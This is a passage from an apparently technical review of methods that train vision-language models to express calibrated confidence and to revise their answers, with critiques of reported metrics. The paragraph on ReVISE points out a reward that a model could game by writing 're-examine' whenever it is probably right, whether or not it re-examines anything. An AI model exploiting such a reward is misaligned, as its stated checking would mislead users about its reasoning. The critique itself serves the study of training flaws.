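
Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, handle damaged images more carefully than Du and colleagues, whose noise training rewards a drop in confidence whether or not accuracy falls. They give a model four versions of each medical question, pairing either the real scan or a black image with either the original or altered answer options, and the model answers each version ten times. Training then pushes the model's confidence on each version towards its share of right answers, and pushes differences in confidence between versions to match differences in accuracy. If the model is right eight times out of ten with the scan and three times with the black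 image, its confidence should be 50 percentage points lower with the black image. If it is right eight times with either, it was answering from the wording, and its confidence should stay the same.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ties confidence to the quality of the visual evidence, and trains a model to rank its confidence across several attempts at the same question. It reports that this improves accuracy too.

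### Confidence for each sentence

With only a single confidence score at the end of a long answer, the reader can't tell which part is doubtful. *MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaVA-NeXT 7B to add a phrase such as "I'm uncertain about this" or "with no doubts at all" to every sentence. In the paper's motivating example, a model mistakes a drum for a shield, reasons coherently from there, and reports high confidence in the whole response. A phrase of doubt after "shield" would show the reader where the mistake is.

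The phrases for the first round of training were chosen by scoring each sentence with three measures based on token probabilities and one that compares the sentence with the image. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for sentences that matched a reference explanation written by GPT-4o, and for confidence that agreed with both how well the sentences matched and the model's internal scores.

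The reported 7.5% reduction in calibration error is 7.5 percentage points, measured against the best rival training method. It applies to a sentence-level error that averages the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, which can reward overconfidence. If each sentence has a 70% chance of being right, a model that reports 70% confidence gets an error of 0.42, while one that always reports 100% gets 0.30. An improvement on this measure is therefore weak evidence of better calibration. Ordinary expected calibration error on final answers is more informative, and it improved by only about 3 points over the same rival, to between 0.32 and 0.35. That is still far better than the untrained model's 0.56 to 0.62 when asked to give its confidence as a number.

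Removing the image comparison raised the sentence-level error by 3 to 5 points, but removing any one of the text-based measures raised it by a similar amount. So the evidence that the phrases reflect the image in particular is modest.

### Do the gains carry over to new tests?

Senoglu and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and then tested it on two other collections. The table shows scores before and after training.

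| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA (new) | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (new) | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

The low calibration errors on the new tests may overstate how well the training transferred. The trained model's Brier score on both tests was about 0.25, which is what a model would get by reporting 50% on every question. The method includes an "anchor" that pulls confidence towards 50%, and for this model it had four times the weight of the Brier term. With only those two terms, the best confidence to report would be 0.2p + 0.4, where p is the chance of being right, so a model with a 90% chance of being right should report 58%. The term that compares the four versions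 spreads the reports out again, but much of the apparent transfer could still come from confidence moving towards 50%, which gives a low calibration error on a test where accuracy is 46%.

That retreat can't explain the AUROC of 0.640 on PMC-VQA, so some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did transfer. Qwen2-VL-7B, trained with a weaker anchor, did better on PMC-VQA, with an AUROC of 0.703 and a Brier score of 0.216. On MedXpertQA, neither model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

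The anchor also raised calibration error on OmniMedVQA, where the questions were familiar, probably because it made the model too unsure of answers it got right. A hospital that sent every answer below 70% confidence to a doctor might refer many correct answers needlessly.

Training a model to express confidence more accurately can make its answers less accurate, so Senoglu and colleagues add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. Without the penalty, MedGemma lost 15.0 points of accuracy on PMC-VQA and 11.3 on MedXpertQA, but only 2.0 on the test it had trained for. A developer who checked only that last test could easily miss the larger losses.

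Transfer was uneven for Xiao and colleagues as well. After training, Qwen3-VL-4B's calibration error on MMMU-Pro was still 0.335, barely better than the best rival's 0.340. Its accuracy on MathVista rose from 67.9% to 73.0% with training, but the best rival reached 77.2%.

### Training a model to revise

Prompting alone repairs few misreadings, so some researchers train models to revise. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) first tested whether existing reasoning models could do this. They planted an error in the reasoning on 1,000 MathVista problems and looked for words such as "wait" or "check" afterwards. These words appeared in about one response in ten, and in those responses LLaVA-CoT reached the right answer 28% of the time and VL-Rethinker 64%.

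Sherlock trains an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of better and worse responses. The model learns to keep the correct beginning of a response and rewrite the faulty remainder. After three rounds of revision, its average score on eight tests rose from 64.1 to 65.4, while the reasoning models LLaVA-CoT and Mulberry each lost a fraction of a point. A majority vote over eight separate answers would have raised Sherlock's score to 65.1.

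The image stays in the model's input during revision, but nothing makes the model examine it again. In the paper's opening example, which asks whether one circle is smaller than another, the first response describes the circles as identical but then answers "yes". The revision corrects the answer to match that description. Sherlock's last stage of training could reinforce a misreading, because it uses questions without an answer key and treats a revised response as good when three successive revisions give the same answer. The revisions would also agree if the model misread the image the same way each time.

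Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) do make the model look at the image again in *Think, Look, and Revise*. Their system, ReVISE, can use tools to zoom in, detect objects, trace edges and estimate depth, and learns to check whether a tool's output fits the question. For example, if a detector marks the wrong photograph on a wall, the model can reject the result and search with a more specific description. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

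| Test | Untrained | Similar training, no tools | ReVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting) | 76.5% | 86.9% | 92.9% |
| CV-Bench (counting and spatial position) | 74.4% | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| BLINK-HARD (hard visual questions) | 50.0% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 68.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Training without tools produced most of the gain on the first three tests. Having the model look again added 3 to 6 points, a useful improvement for errors of perception. The drop on MathVista matters to anyone who wants help with geometry.

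ReVISE also gives the model an odd incentive. It adds a point if the model writes "re-examine" and ends up right, and subtracts one if the model writes it and ends up wrong. Writing the word raises the expected reward whenever the model is more likely than not to be right, even if there is nothing to re-examine. On the hardest questions, where a second look might help most, writing it lowers the expected reward unless the second look makes a right answer more likely than not.

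In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a model's confidence to decide when it should revise its answer. After answering, the model judges its answer under five different yes-or-no prompts, and the average probability of "yes" becomes its confidence. If this is below 50%, the model tries again, up to three answers in all. Training pushes the confidence towards correctness, partly with a Brier term. The image remains available at each step, but the model gets no enlarged or altered view of it.

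Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly between accepting and rethinking 69% of the time with prompting and 77% with training. Its final accuracy after training was 63.1%, compared with 55.1% for the untrained model. To isolate the cause of that gain, the paper includes a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the scores it reports for that method match the untrained model's to the second decimal place on every test. They were probably copied, so the paper doesn't show how much ordinary training would have achieved.

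These papers don't report directly how often their methods spoil right answers. Ding and Zhang report only net changes, although their training discourages the model from making a good response worse. A net gain of 1.3 points could mean that the model repaired 3.3% of all answers and spoiled 2%. Cheng and colleagues measure how often reinforcement learning recovers from tool errors made at the earlier training stage, but not how often it introduces new ones. Zhu and colleagues use a decision score that combines right answers accepted with wrong ones sent back. Their count of turns is a little worrying. On ScienceQA, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 2.14 turns out of a possible three, so it must have rethought at least 57% of the questions, yet even the untrained model got 80% right at the first attempt. Unless the paper counts checks as turns, the trained model was sending back many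 answers that needed no repair.

### Larger models and commercial developers

Nearly all of these experiments use models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues' method reached a calibration error of 0.082 on the largest model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so it still helps at that size. Frontier models are much larger and go through far more training of other kinds, which could strengthen or undo the effect.

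In related work, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to state when a task is impossible. This training rewards abstention but doesn't require the model to report how well it read an image it was given.
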